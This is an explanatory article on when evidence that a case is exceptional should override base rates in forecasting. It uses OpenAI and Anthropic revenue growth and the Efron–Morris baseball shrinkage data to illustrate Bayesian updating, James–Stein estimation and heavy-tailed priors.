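# When Evidence of Exceptionality Should Override Base Rates in Forecasting Technology Trends

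## What is a base rate, and what does it mean to override one?

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of the same kind. People who forecast technology trends, such as how fast a product will spread or a company's sales will grow, usually start from a base rate because it draws on many cases instead of one. Overriding it means giving the current case's own record more weight than the record of past cases, which forecasters sometimes do when the current case looks very different from the others. The risk is that an ordinary case on a lucky run can look just like an outlier, a case whose true level is far from the rest of its group.

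Overriding a base rate can change a forecast greatly. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of $100 billion for 2028, up from about $13 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found seven US companies in the past fifty years that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue in less than a decade. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, and the median company in the group grew 1.3× a year. Growth at that pace from $13 billion gives about $29 billion in 2028. But OpenAI's revenue was then growing about 3× a year, and three more years of that give about $350 billion. The two forecasts differ by a factor of twelve, and OpenAI's own projection falls between them.

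Both calculations are crude. The seven companies are a sample biased toward success, since all of them reached $100 billion, and Epoch AI found no company of that size that had tripled its revenue in a single year. By late 2026 the precedents looked like the worse guide. The forecasting firm FutureSearch expected OpenAI to end the year with annualized revenue of $63 billion to $68 billion, more than double what the median precedent implied for 2028. One such result does not show that a forecaster in 2025 should have ignored the precedents, because unlikely outcomes sometimes happen even when the odds were estimated correctly.

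### Reference classes and regression to the mean

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) builds one for OpenAI from US public companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion. It contains 18,897 five-year records between 1950 and 2024. Sales grew by 7.0% a year on average, and no company came near the 108% a year that OpenAI's forecast for 2024 to 2029 implied.

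Some base rates deserve more trust than others. In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, professional forecaster Ryan Beck compares two base rates of 5%. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person drawn at random has a 5% chance of having it. If North Korea had tested a long-range missile in 5% of the past fifty years, 5% might be a sensible starting point for next year, but next year is not a random draw, because whether a test takes place depends on politics. Company growth is much more like missile testing than hair color, so its base rates deserve less trust.

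Every case also belongs to many classes. OpenAI is a US company, a software company, a start-up that loses money and a seller of a new general-purpose technology, and each class has its own record. In an 1876 passage that Beck quotes, the logician John Venn observed that a narrower class resembles the case more closely, but that a class narrowed too far leaves the forecaster with too few cases. The choice of class can change a forecast by decades. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" method uses base rates of past technological development to estimate when artificial general intelligence will arrive. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the method's central estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of the century, depending on what counts as one "trial" and on how fast research inputs grow.

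Base rates matter most for extreme cases because of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones. This happens because luck helped produce the extreme results. If a thousand companies had identical prospects, some would still do very well in any given year through a lucky contract or a rival's mistake. The next year, the ten best would on average do no better than the rest, because their luck would not carry over. Real companies do differ in their prospects, so the best performers usually fall back only part of the way, and statisticians use shrinkage formulas to estimate how far. Epoch AI found two cases that look like this. Gilead Sciences more than doubled its revenue in 2014 on a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere Energy did so in 2022 on a spike in gas prices. Revenue at both companies levelled off and then declined within two years.

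### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the terms "inside view" and "outside view" for two ways of forecasting, and forecasters still quote the definitions in Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Someone who takes the inside view studies the case itself, including the plan, the obstacles and the scenarios for what comes next. Someone who takes the outside view ignores most of that, collects statistics on similar cases and asks where among them this one probably falls. In an example from the forum LessWrong, a person has a project due in 30 days. On the inside view it should take five days, because the person can do a fifth of the work each day. On the outside view it will probably take 30, because all of the person's earlier projects were finished just before the deadline. Kahneman and Lovallo argued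 that decision makers tend to see their problems as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and end up too optimistic.

Their definition puts the extrapolation of current trends in the inside view. That surprises people, because a trend line is numerical and feels more objective than a story. Beck, following the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, warns that some forecasters now use "outside view" for trend extrapolation, and even for their own hunches about what is common. OpenAI's growth of 3× a year is data about one company, and it becomes an outside-view argument only when someone counts how often similar trends have continued.

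The usual advice is to start with the base rate and then consider the specifics of the case. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training and testing environment for AI forecasting agents, includes instructions to work in this order. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height when you know only the city she lives in. The best guess is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team, you raise your guess from that average by an amount that can be calculated.

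### Bayes' rule in odds form

A prior is the probability a forecaster holds before counting the evidence on the case at hand. Forecasters often use the base rate as the prior, though the two can differ. For example, an event that appears in none of 18,897 records has a base rate of zero, but a prior of zero would mean that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind. Mauboussin and Callahan mention a standard fix, which is to use 1 ÷ (N + 2) as the prior, where N is the number of records. Here it gives about 1 in 19,000.

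Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on a prior. In odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If one case in a thousand in some class is exceptional, the prior odds that a given case is exceptional are 1 to 999.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Posterior odds | Probability that the case is exceptional |
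|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 999 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 100,000 to 999 | 99% |

If about one case in 1,000 is exceptional, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 still leaves a 99% chance that a case is ordinary, though most people would consider such evidence strong. *Bayesian Updating* (2014), a set of MIT course notes, gives a similar medical example. Marfan syndrome affects one person in 15,000. A particular eye abnormality appears in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it, which is also a likelihood ratio of 10. A person with the abnormality still has only about one chance in 1,500 of having the syndrome.

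It can help to count in powers of ten, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* does, because this turns the multiplication into addition. Odds of 1 to 999 are about three powers of ten below even, and each likelihood ratio of 10 raises them by one. Three independent pieces of evidence of that strength would therefore bring the odds to about even. But it is hard to find evidence that is independent. Twelve good quarters at one company may all come from a single popular product, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

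The likelihood ratio is also limited by how often ordinary cases produce the same record. If one in a hundred would do so, through luck, a passing craze or bad bookkeeping, the ratio cannot exceed 100, however well the record fits an exceptional case. With prior odds of 1 to 999, the probability that the case is exceptional then stays below about 9%. A forecaster who wants to overcome a low prior should therefore put most of the effort into estimating how often ordinary cases produce such a record.

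People who rely on intuition tend to ignore the prior. Beck describes a 1973 experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky gave participants personality sketches. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Participants knew the odds for a random draw, but once they had read a sketch, they judged by how well it fitted each profession and largely ignored the makeup of the pool. By Bayes' rule, a sketch twice as typical of engineers as of lawyers should give a 46% chance of an engineer in the first pool and 82% in the second.

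### Three meanings of "overriding"

Forecasters use the one word for three different operations, and each needs its own kind of justification.

Strong evidence can outweigh an unchanged prior if the likelihood ratio is large enough, as in the bottom row of the table. Mauboussin and Callahan name two facts that should raise OpenAI's chances in this way: ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine for TikTok, and OpenAI's sales grew by about 250% in 2025. Strictly speaking, this does not depart from the base rate, which is still part of the calculation.

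A forecaster can instead change the assumed shape of the prior. Under a normal curve with the mean and spread of Mauboussin and Callahan's sample, about three companies in a million would grow by 55% to 60% a year for five years, but in the actual records about one in a thousand did. Growth rates follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal curve. This correction applies to companies in general and requires no evidence about OpenAI, but it can greatly change the forecast. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a prior of one in a thousand to 50%, but raises a prior of three in a million to only 0.3%.

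The remaining operation is to replace the reference class because the old cases arose under different conditions. Beck's example is inflation after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. US inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years and in none of the last 30, so a forecaster could have defended a base rate anywhere between 0% and 20%. But almost none of those years included anything like a global pandemic, and inflation surged. Beck asks whether the underlying conditions have changed dramatically and advises keeping the base rate when in doubt. A single fact can be enough to override it. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a person who regularly goes to the cinema has just broken a leg, so their usual rate of attendance is no longer a good guide.

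Replacing the reference class is the easiest of these moves to abuse, because a forecaster can nearly always find a class that gives the desired answer. It can also lead to double counting. For example, a forecaster might move OpenAI out of the class of ordinary companies because it grows so fast, then cite the same growth as evidence that it will beat the new class too.

### Three questions about an exceptional case

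Whether a case is exceptional now, whether it will stay so, and how far it will go are also separate questions. A case that stays exceptional for years may still stop well short of where its admirers expect. In late 2026, these questions had different answers for Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models.

Whether Anthropic was exceptional then can be measured. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's filing for its stock market listing that revenue in the three months to September 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The annual figure depends on the measure. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains that the company's "run rate" of $81 billion at the end of October multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a year's worth of monthly subscriptions. Multiplying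 the September quarter's revenue by four gives about $68 billion. On either figure, Anthropic had outgrown every company on Epoch AI's list.

Whether Anthropic's growth stays exceptional is a question of persistence, the degree to which a high result in one period predicts a high result in the next. Its growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company warned in its filing of a further slowdown, possibly a sharp one. Even so, 47% a quarter compounds to more than 4× a year. Reasonable forecasts varied widely. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investor newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), put the next year's revenue at about $82 billion if the slowdown continued, and at $193 billion or more using any growth rate that could be measured from the filing. The lower figure already looks doubtful because the run rate was about that high two days after publication, so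 revenue would have had to stop growing almost at once for the forecast to hold.

How far revenue can grow depends on the size of the market, which is hard to infer from the growth rate. Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth starts out exponential, then slows and levels off. Early on, a curve with a low ceiling can look the same as one with a high ceiling. Epoch AI tried to estimate a ceiling for OpenAI's near-term revenue from the value of work AI could improve. If AI made all work that can be done remotely 10% more productive, and OpenAI captured a tenth of the gain, its revenue would be around $220 billion a year. Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, cites more than $40 trillion of work by the world's knowledge workers, a figure that counts all their wages. We can't tell from past growth which number is nearer the limit. Epoch AI found four US companies before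 OpenAI whose revenue had gone from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion.

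## How far should an extreme result be pulled toward the average?

How far an extreme result is likely to fall back toward its group's average depends on how much the group's members truly differ and how much luck affects each result.

### The basic rule

Suppose each observed result is the sum of a true level and luck, and that luck averages out to zero and has nothing to do with the true level. The standard shrinkage rule is then:

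estimate = group mean + B × (observed − group mean)

B = variance of true levels ÷ (variance of true levels + variance of luck)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. B ranges from 0, where the forecaster ignores the result and uses the group mean, to 1, where the forecaster takes the result at face value.

The formula balances two kinds of error. Suppose a forecaster moves a fraction b of the way from the group mean to the result. Luck in the result enters the estimate at b times its size, which adds b² × (variance of luck) to the average squared error. The estimate also misses a share 1 − b of the true gap between the case and its group, which adds (1 − b)² × (variance of true levels). The sum is smallest when b equals B. If true levels and luck both follow normal curves, Bayes' rule gives the same answer, with the distribution of true levels in the group as the prior.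 Efron's textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives the formula that way.

Batting averages in baseball are a convenient example. A batting average is a player's hits divided by official attempts, called at-bats, so .400 means four hits in ten. Suppose the true averages of a group of players center on .265 with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of .030. A player who is hitting .400 would get these estimates:

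| At-bats so far | Standard deviation of luck | B | Estimated true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | .066 | .17 | .288 |
| 450 | .021 | .68 | .356 |
| 4,500 | .007 | .95 | .394 |

Ten times as many at-bats cut the variance due to luck to a tenth, so B rises. B also rises if the players' true averages differ more. If the standard deviation of those averages were .060 instead of .030, B after 45 at-bats would be .45 and the estimate .326.

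B doesn't depend on how extreme the result is, so every player with 45 at-bats keeps the same fraction of the gap from the average. Keeping the same fraction is right when true levels follow a normal curve, but not when they follow a heavy-tailed distribution.

The rule predicts a decline even when ability has not changed. *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* (Albert, 2024) describes a model in which a baseball team has the same ability two years running. If the team wins 58.5% of its games in the first year, it has a 74% chance of doing worse in the second. Between 1987 and 1996, about the same share of actual division winners did worse the following season.

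### Stein's result

Forecasters rarely know the variance of true levels. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that when someone estimates three or more quantities at once, another method has a lower total expected squared error than using each observed result as the estimate, whatever the true values are. This holds even though the observed result is right on average for any given case. The proof assumes that luck in each result is independent, follows a normal curve and has the same known variance. With only one or two quantities, no method has a lower expected error than the observed results for all true values.

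In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, published an explicit formula that does better. The version most people use pulls every result toward the average of all the results, and it estimates B from how spread out they are:

B = 1 − (N − 3) × (variance of luck) ÷ S

N is the number of cases, and S is the sum of their squared distances from the average. If all the cases had the same true level, S would be about N − 1 times the variance of luck, and B would be close to zero. If the results are much more scattered than luck can explain, S is large and B is close to 1. The formula has N − 3 instead of N − 1 because S is noisy, and dividing by a noisy number gives too large an answer on average. This version needs at least four cases because the average is also estimated from the data.

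The reduction in error can be large. If the forecaster pulls toward a value chosen in advance, and all the true levels happen to equal it, the total expected error is 2 units for any number of cases, against N units for the raw results. As the true levels move away from that value, the error rises toward N but never reaches it. Having to estimate B adds fairly little error. With ten cases and as much true variation as luck, the expected error is only 20% higher than if the forecaster knew the variance of the true levels.

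Results that are right on average can still mislead if taken at face value. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, distinguish between asking what results a given true level will produce and asking what true level lies behind a given result. A true .300 hitter will, on average, hit .300. But most players who have hit .300 over a few weeks in a league that averages .265 are somewhat worse than .300 hitters and have been lucky. A forecaster starts from the result and wants the true level, so only the second question matters.

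The theorem also holds for unrelated quantities. Vassend and colleagues repeat an example in which a forecaster estimates the batting averages of 18 players together with the share of foreign cars in Chicago. If 40% of sampled cars are foreign, the method pulls that figure down toward the overall average of about 27%. If the forecaster counts domestic cars instead, the method pulls 60% down, which implies a foreign share above 40%. Both versions lower the total expected error, though they move the estimate of foreign cars in opposite directions. So a forecaster can't use the theorem to decide which group a case belongs in. The gain is also small when the true levels are far apart, so it is still better to choose a group whose members are alike.

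### Eighteen baseball players

The best-known test is in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975). It used the batting averages of 18 major league players who had exactly 45 at-bats early in the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season, about 370 more at-bats on average. The early averages had a mean of .265 and a standard deviation of .070. Luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about .066 among equally able players, so there was little sign that these players differed much in ability. The formula gives B = .212.

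Roberto Clemente of Pittsburgh had the best start, with 18 hits and an average of .400. The estimate for Clemente is .265 + .212 × (.400 − .265) = .294. Thurman Munson of New York had hit .178, and the same calculation raises that to .247. These are some of the results, as Efron's chapter gives them:

| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
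| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .285 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .261 | .230 |
| Scott | .222 | .256 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .242 | .200 |

The total squared error across all 18 players was .077 for the early averages and .022 for the shrunken ones, a fall of about 70%. Predicting .265 for everyone would have achieved most of that reduction, with a total error of about .024. The players' individual records after 45 at-bats therefore improved the forecasts very little.

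A much larger test had a similar result. *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) used the first three months of the 2005 season to predict batting averages in the last three for 567 players. Using each player's own average was less accurate than predicting the overall mean of .240 for everyone, while the best shrinkage method had about 40% less error than the overall mean. But much of that gain depended on the mix of players. Pitchers, whom teams don't hire for their batting, averaged .153 in the first half, and everyone else averaged .255. When Brown treated them as two groups, predicting each group's own mean was much more accurate than using a single mean, and about as good as the better shrinkage methods.

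Clemente's estimate is .294 in Efron's chapter and .290 in the 1975 paper. The variance of luck in a batting average depends slightly on the player's true average, so Efron and Morris first converted the averages to a scale on which it is nearly the same for everyone. On that scale B is .209 and the center of the group corresponds to about .263, which gives .290 after converting back. The gap is too small to matter for most purposes, but it determines whether shrinkage improved Clemente's estimate. His final average was .346, so the raw average of .400 missed by .054, the estimate of .294 by .052, and the estimate of .290 by .056.

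### A lower total, but not for everyone

In Efron and Morris's figures, shrinkage gave a better estimate for 15 of the 18 players and a worse one for Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez. The theorem allows this because it concerns only the total error. Efron's chapter shows the problem in a simulation with ten true values, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4.00. Over 1,000 runs, the James–Stein formula reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates for all nine ordinary cases. It nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

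Stein noted in 1956 that someone who cares about only one quantity gains nothing from other unknown quantities, so a lower total error must come with a larger error somewhere. In the worst case, one member of a large group accounts for about half of the error that remains after shrinkage. Efron and Morris calculated that, with 18 players, shrinkage could make the expected squared error for a single player 4.6 times as large. They also proposed a cap on how far any estimate may move from the player's own average.

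Someone forecasting a single company or technology doesn't care about the total error over a group, so Stein's theorem gives them no reason to shrink their estimate. The basic rule can give them one because it minimizes the expected error for a single case, but only if they can treat the case as a typical draw from the group. They can't do that if they already have good evidence that the case is unusual.

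An error in B also distorts the estimate most for extreme results. If the true value of B for the 18 players had been .4 instead of .212, the estimate for a player hitting .265 would not change, but Clemente's would rise from .294 to .319. A formula in Efron's chapter accounts for this by widening the range of plausible values as a result gets further from the average, which makes Clemente's range about 60% wider than an average player's. Morris later calculated ranges of this kind for all 18 players, and every player's final average, including Clemente's, fell inside his range.

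### What Clemente's earlier record would have added

Efron and Morris wrote that they included Clemente because they wanted an unusually good hitter in the sample, to test the method on at least one extreme case. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats on April 26 or May 3. A Swarthmore College note on the data set describes Clemente as "presumed to be an outlier". The researchers therefore used what they knew about Clemente to choose the sample, but the formula used only results from 45 at-bats.

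Clemente's presence also changed the estimates for everyone else. For the other 17 players alone, the formula gives a B of only about .06, because their early averages were no more spread out than luck would make them. Including Clemente more than tripled B for the whole group, but that was still much too low for Clemente, whose estimate would have needed a B of about .6 to reach .346.

Baseball-Reference's *Standard Batting* lists 2,559 hits in 8,142 at-bats for Clemente from 1955 to 1969, an average of .314, which anyone could have looked up that spring. Over the last three of those seasons he averaged .332. Stein's paper suggested pulling toward the result of an earlier experiment, and Clemente's earlier seasons make that easy. From 1960 to 1969 he hit .328 overall, and his yearly averages had a standard deviation of about .021. Luck alone would produce about .020 over seasons of that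 length, so his true level seems to have barely changed in ten years.

With .328 as the center, B for the 45 at-bats is close to zero, and the estimate stays at about .328. Even if Clemente's true average varied from year to year with a standard deviation of .020, B would be only about .08, and the estimate would be .333, which misses the final result by .013 instead of .052. The hot start still counts for almost nothing, so almost all of the improvement comes from using a better center. Efron's chapter similarly says that Clemente "shouldn't have been shrunk so drastically" toward less talented players.

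Clemente's earlier record should be used with care. He was 35, an age at which a decline would not have been surprising, and Brown notes that using earlier seasons raises the question of whether batters keep the same ability from year to year. It also matters why the researchers chose him. If they chose him for his career record, his career average is the natural value to pull the estimate toward. Albert's account also mentions the .400 start, and choosing a player for a strong start makes it more likely that the start was partly luck. Either way, the estimate should be well below .400.

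Shrinkage toward a player's own record can also support an extreme conclusion. The baseball player Ty Cobb batted above .400 in 1911, 1912 and 1922. Morris asked whether Cobb's true average had ever been that high or whether he had been lucky. To find out, Morris pulled each season's average toward a smooth curve through Cobb's whole career instead of toward other players' averages. Albert repeated the calculation with modern methods and estimated a 76% chance that Cobb's true average had exceeded .400 in at least one season.

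## When should one case escape the pull toward the average?

With a normal prior, the shrinkage rule reduces every result's gap from the average by the same proportion, however extreme the result. This follows from the shape of the normal curve, so a forecaster who wants to treat exceptional cases differently has to assume a different shape.

Many combinations of true level and luck could have produced any given result. Under a normal curve, the logarithm of a value's probability falls with the square of its distance from the center. The most probable combination is therefore the one that makes this sum smallest:

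t² ÷ 2V + (x − t)² ÷ 2L

Here x is the result and t is the true level, both measured from the group average. V is the variance of true levels, and L is the variance of luck. The sum is smallest when t = x × V ÷ (V + L), so the true level accounts for the same share of the result's gap from the average whether x is 1 or 100.

Suppose V and L are both 1 and a case comes in 10 above the average. The estimate is 5, which attributes the result to a true level five standard deviations above average plus five standard deviations of good luck. Under a normal curve, each of those happens about once in 3.5 million cases. The two together are still far more likely than a true level 10 above average under a normal prior. Most people would sooner conclude that the case doesn't belong with the others.

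In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron (2010) called this the "Clemente problem", after the hitter who started the season at .400 and whom the rule estimated at about .290. The stakes are higher outside baseball. In *Rejoinder* (2010), a reply to commentators, Efron wrote that people might be less happy to see "the Clemente of drugs" treated the same way. A larger V would not solve the problem. It weakens the pull on every case in equal proportion, including those that were merely lucky, as Pericchi and Pérez (2026) point out in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*.

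### Capping the pull

In 1972, three years before their baseball paper, Efron and Morris proposed a compromise that they called limited translation. The forecaster shrinks as usual until the estimate has moved a set distance D from the result, and then stops:

- if the usual pull is less than D, use the usual estimate
- if it is more than D, use the result moved by exactly D toward the average

This limits the error on any one case and gives up only a small part of the reduction in total error. Protecting extreme cases can even reduce total error further. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes that cases far from the bulk get poor estimates themselves and also make the James–Stein formula less efficient overall.

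With the cap D set to .066, one standard deviation of luck in the baseball data, Clemente's estimate is .334 instead of .294. The cap also changes the estimates for Robinson, Howard, Munson and Alvis, and it lowers the total squared error for all 18 players from .022 to about .019. But one standard deviation is an arbitrary choice, and the sample included an unusual hitter on purpose, which favors any rule that pulls unusual hitters less toward the average.

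*Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) adapts this rule to studies that combine new data with older data. Once the two disagree by more than a cutoff, the older data move the estimate by a fixed amount, no matter how large the disagreement is.

### Priors with heavier tails

A forecaster can get similar behavior without an added rule by choosing a prior with heavier tails. Under a double-exponential prior, the probability density falls by the same factor with each further unit of distance from the center, so the pull levels off at a constant. Under a Cauchy prior, the density far from the center falls only as the inverse square of the distance. Each further unit there makes a true level only slightly less probable, so the pull shrinks toward zero as the result gets more extreme.

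The table compares the three priors when luck has a standard deviation of 1. The normal prior also has a standard deviation of 1, and the other two are chosen so that, as under the normal prior, half of all true levels lie within 0.67 of the average.

| Result | Normal prior | Double-exponential prior | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
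| 10 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 |

The choice of prior hardly matters for a result of 2, but for a result of 10 the estimates range from 5.0 to 9.8. Pericchi and Pérez describe the double-exponential prior as essentially a limited translation rule, and here it never moves a result by more than about 1.03.

These priors imply very different rates of extreme cases. About one true level in 1.7 million is more than 5 away from the average under the normal prior, compared with one in 170 under the double-exponential prior and one in 12 under the Cauchy prior. Few forecasters would accept a rate of one in 12 for a group that otherwise looks ordinary.

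Horseshoe priors are a more recent answer to that difficulty. They give each case its own spread, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Kulkarni, DasGupta and Vidakovic (2026) explain in *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* that the fraction of the gap that shrinkage removes then has a U-shaped distribution, with most of its probability near 0 and near 1, so a case is likely to keep either nearly all of its gap or almost none. Bhadra, Datta and colleagues (2016) explain in *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* that a heavy tail is not enough when most cases sit at the average, because small deviations are then mostly noise and an ordinary heavy-tailed prior leaves too much of them in place. A horseshoe prior also has a sharp spike at the center, which removes them.

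A forecaster can also arrive at the Cauchy estimates without believing that exceptional cases are common. Pericchi and Pérez show that they are the best estimates under a normal prior if errors on cases far from the average count for more than the same errors on ordinary cases. Someone choosing which start-ups to fund might reasonably weigh errors that way. But the resulting number reflects how much each kind of error matters to the forecaster as well as what the forecaster believes, so it should not be passed on as a plain prediction.

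### Tests on hitters and product experiments

Pericchi and Pérez fitted seven models to the 18 players. In three, they estimated the center and spread of the prior from the data, as Efron and Morris had done. In the other four, they placed priors on the center and spread as well, an approach called full Bayes. The last column compares each model's total squared error with that of the original method.

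| Prior on players' true averages | Estimate for Clemente | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, fitted to the data (the original) | .290 | 100% |
| Double-exponential, fitted | .304 | 99% |
| Cauchy, fitted | .314 | 95% |
| Normal, full Bayes | .282 | 100% |
| Double-exponential, full Bayes | .298 | 98% |
| Cauchy, full Bayes, heavy-tailed prior on the spread | .291 | 93% |
| Cauchy, full Bayes, heavy-tailed prior on the squared spread | .309 | 93% |

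Pericchi and Pérez conclude that heavy tails alleviate the Clemente problem and reduce total error at the same time, but the fitted Cauchy prior reduced total error only because Clemente's estimate improved so much. The combined error for the other 17 players rose by about 6%. The clearest example is Munson, whose estimate fell from .245 to .238, further from his final .316, because his bad start was more likely to be real under that prior. The spread-based full Bayes model in the sixth row, a close relative of the horseshoe, had the lowest total error because it pulled ordinary players harder toward the middle, but it left Clemente at .291.

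None of the seven models' point predictions came near Clemente's actual .346. But the 80% prediction intervals from the three heavy-tailed Cauchy models included it, while those from the other four did not.

Product experiments give a larger test, with many more cases and with repeat measurements. Technology companies compare versions of a product on randomly chosen users and launch the versions that do best. The measured gains of the winners are too high on average, because luck helped them win. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a study from Meta, used 167 experiments that the company had later repeated on new samples. They compared three ways of predicting the repeat result:

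| Method | Average error (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Take the first result at face value | 1.280 |
| Shrink with one normal prior for all | 1.121 |
| Shrink with a separate spread for each experiment | 1.012 |

The last method gives experiments with more extreme results wider priors, so the pull toward the average fades for the largest effects, as it does under a Cauchy prior. It had about 10% less error than uniform shrinkage, which pulled the best experiments down too far. In simulations, uniform shrinkage did worse than no shrinkage when the true effects had very heavy tails. When the true effects followed the assumed normal curve, without outliers, uniform shrinkage was best and the last method had somewhat more error.

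Mudd and colleagues also address forecasters' common worry that they noticed a case only because it was extreme. If the prior correctly describes all the cases that could have caught their attention, they don't need a further correction for this. But they do need one if they measure a single case repeatedly and keep only its best results, for example by starting a company's growth chart in the quarter that makes its growth look fastest.

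### A worked example with two groups

The choice between pulling a case toward the average and leaving it alone is easiest to follow in an example with two groups. Suppose both groups center on 0, and true levels have a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of cases and 5 for the other 1%. Measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1.

Observed results then have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 in the common group and 25 + 1 = 26 in the rare one. The likelihood ratio for an observation x is the ratio of the two normal curves at that point:

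likelihood ratio = √(2 ÷ 26) × exp(x² ÷ 4 − x² ÷ 52)

For an observation of 5, the likelihood ratio is 0.277 × 320, or about 89. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 89 to 99, and the probability that the case belongs to the rare group is 47%. If it belongs to the common group, B is 1 ÷ 2 and the estimate is 2.5. If it belongs to the rare group, B is 25 ÷ 26 and the estimate is 4.8. Weighting the two estimates by their probabilities gives 0.53 × 2.5 + 0.47 × 4.8 = 3.6.

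The last two columns repeat the calculation with the rare group at 0.1% of cases.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of rare group (1% prior) | Estimate | Probability of rare group (0.1% prior) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 10% | 2.2 | 1% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 89 | 47% | 3.6 | 8% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1,125 | 92% | 5.5 | 53% | 4.5 |

If the rare group makes up 1% of cases, raising the observation from 4 to 6 raises the estimate by 3.3. A small difference in the evidence can therefore justify a large difference in the forecast. This happens only in a narrow range of observations. Below that range the forecaster should shrink the estimate heavily toward the average, and above it hardly at all. A single normal prior with the same variance as the two groups combined would give an estimate of 3.3 for an observation of 6.

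The estimates depend much more on how common the rare group is than on how spread out it is. If the rare group's standard deviation were 3 or 10 instead of 5, the estimate for an observation of 6 would still be between 5.0 and 5.7. But cutting the group's share from 1% to 0.1% raises the observation at which the two groups are equally probable from about 5.0 to 6.0, and cutting it to 0.01% raises that observation to 6.7.

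A forecaster can't learn the share of rare cases from ordinary ones. If the share is 1%, a group of 18, like the baseball players, has an 83% chance of containing no rare cases. Among 100 cases, a forecaster should expect 0.4 observations beyond 5 in either direction if the share is 1%, and 0.07 if it is 0.1%, so most samples of 100 will have none either way. The two shares begin to look different only at about 1,000 cases, where the expected counts are 3.7 and 0.7.

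The baseball data have the same problem. Pericchi and Pérez scored their seven models with two standard measures of how well a model predicts data left out of the fit. The scores ranged from about 52 to 56, with standard errors of about 4, and the normal priors did slightly better. So the 18 early averages gave little basis for choosing between models whose estimates for Clemente ranged from .282 to .314. *Empirical Bayes estimation of normal means* (2019) reports a related problem with a method that learns the prior from the data. The method shrank the largest effects too much, probably because it underestimated the length of the tail, and some of this may be unavoidable when the signals are weak.

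The tail assumption therefore has to come mostly from outside the sample, such as from a much larger record of similar cases. Company growth has such a record, and its tails are heavy. A new kind of technology may have only a handful of precedents, so two careful forecasters can reach very different estimates from the same data. The most useful thing they can do is state the share of exceptional cases each assumes.

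### When the extreme reading is the mistake

In all of these examples, luck followed a normal curve. If measurement errors are also heavy-tailed, an extreme reading may be a reason to distrust the measurement rather than the prior.

In a reversed version of the two-group example, true levels have a standard deviation of 1 for every case. Noise has a standard deviation of 1 in 99% of readings and 5 in the other 1%, perhaps because of a faulty instrument or an accounting error. Observed results have the same two variances as before, 2 and 26, so all the probabilities stay the same. An observation of 6 still has a 92% chance of belonging to the rare group, but that group now consists of bad readings.

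| Observation | Estimate if rare cases are exceptional | Estimate if rare readings are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

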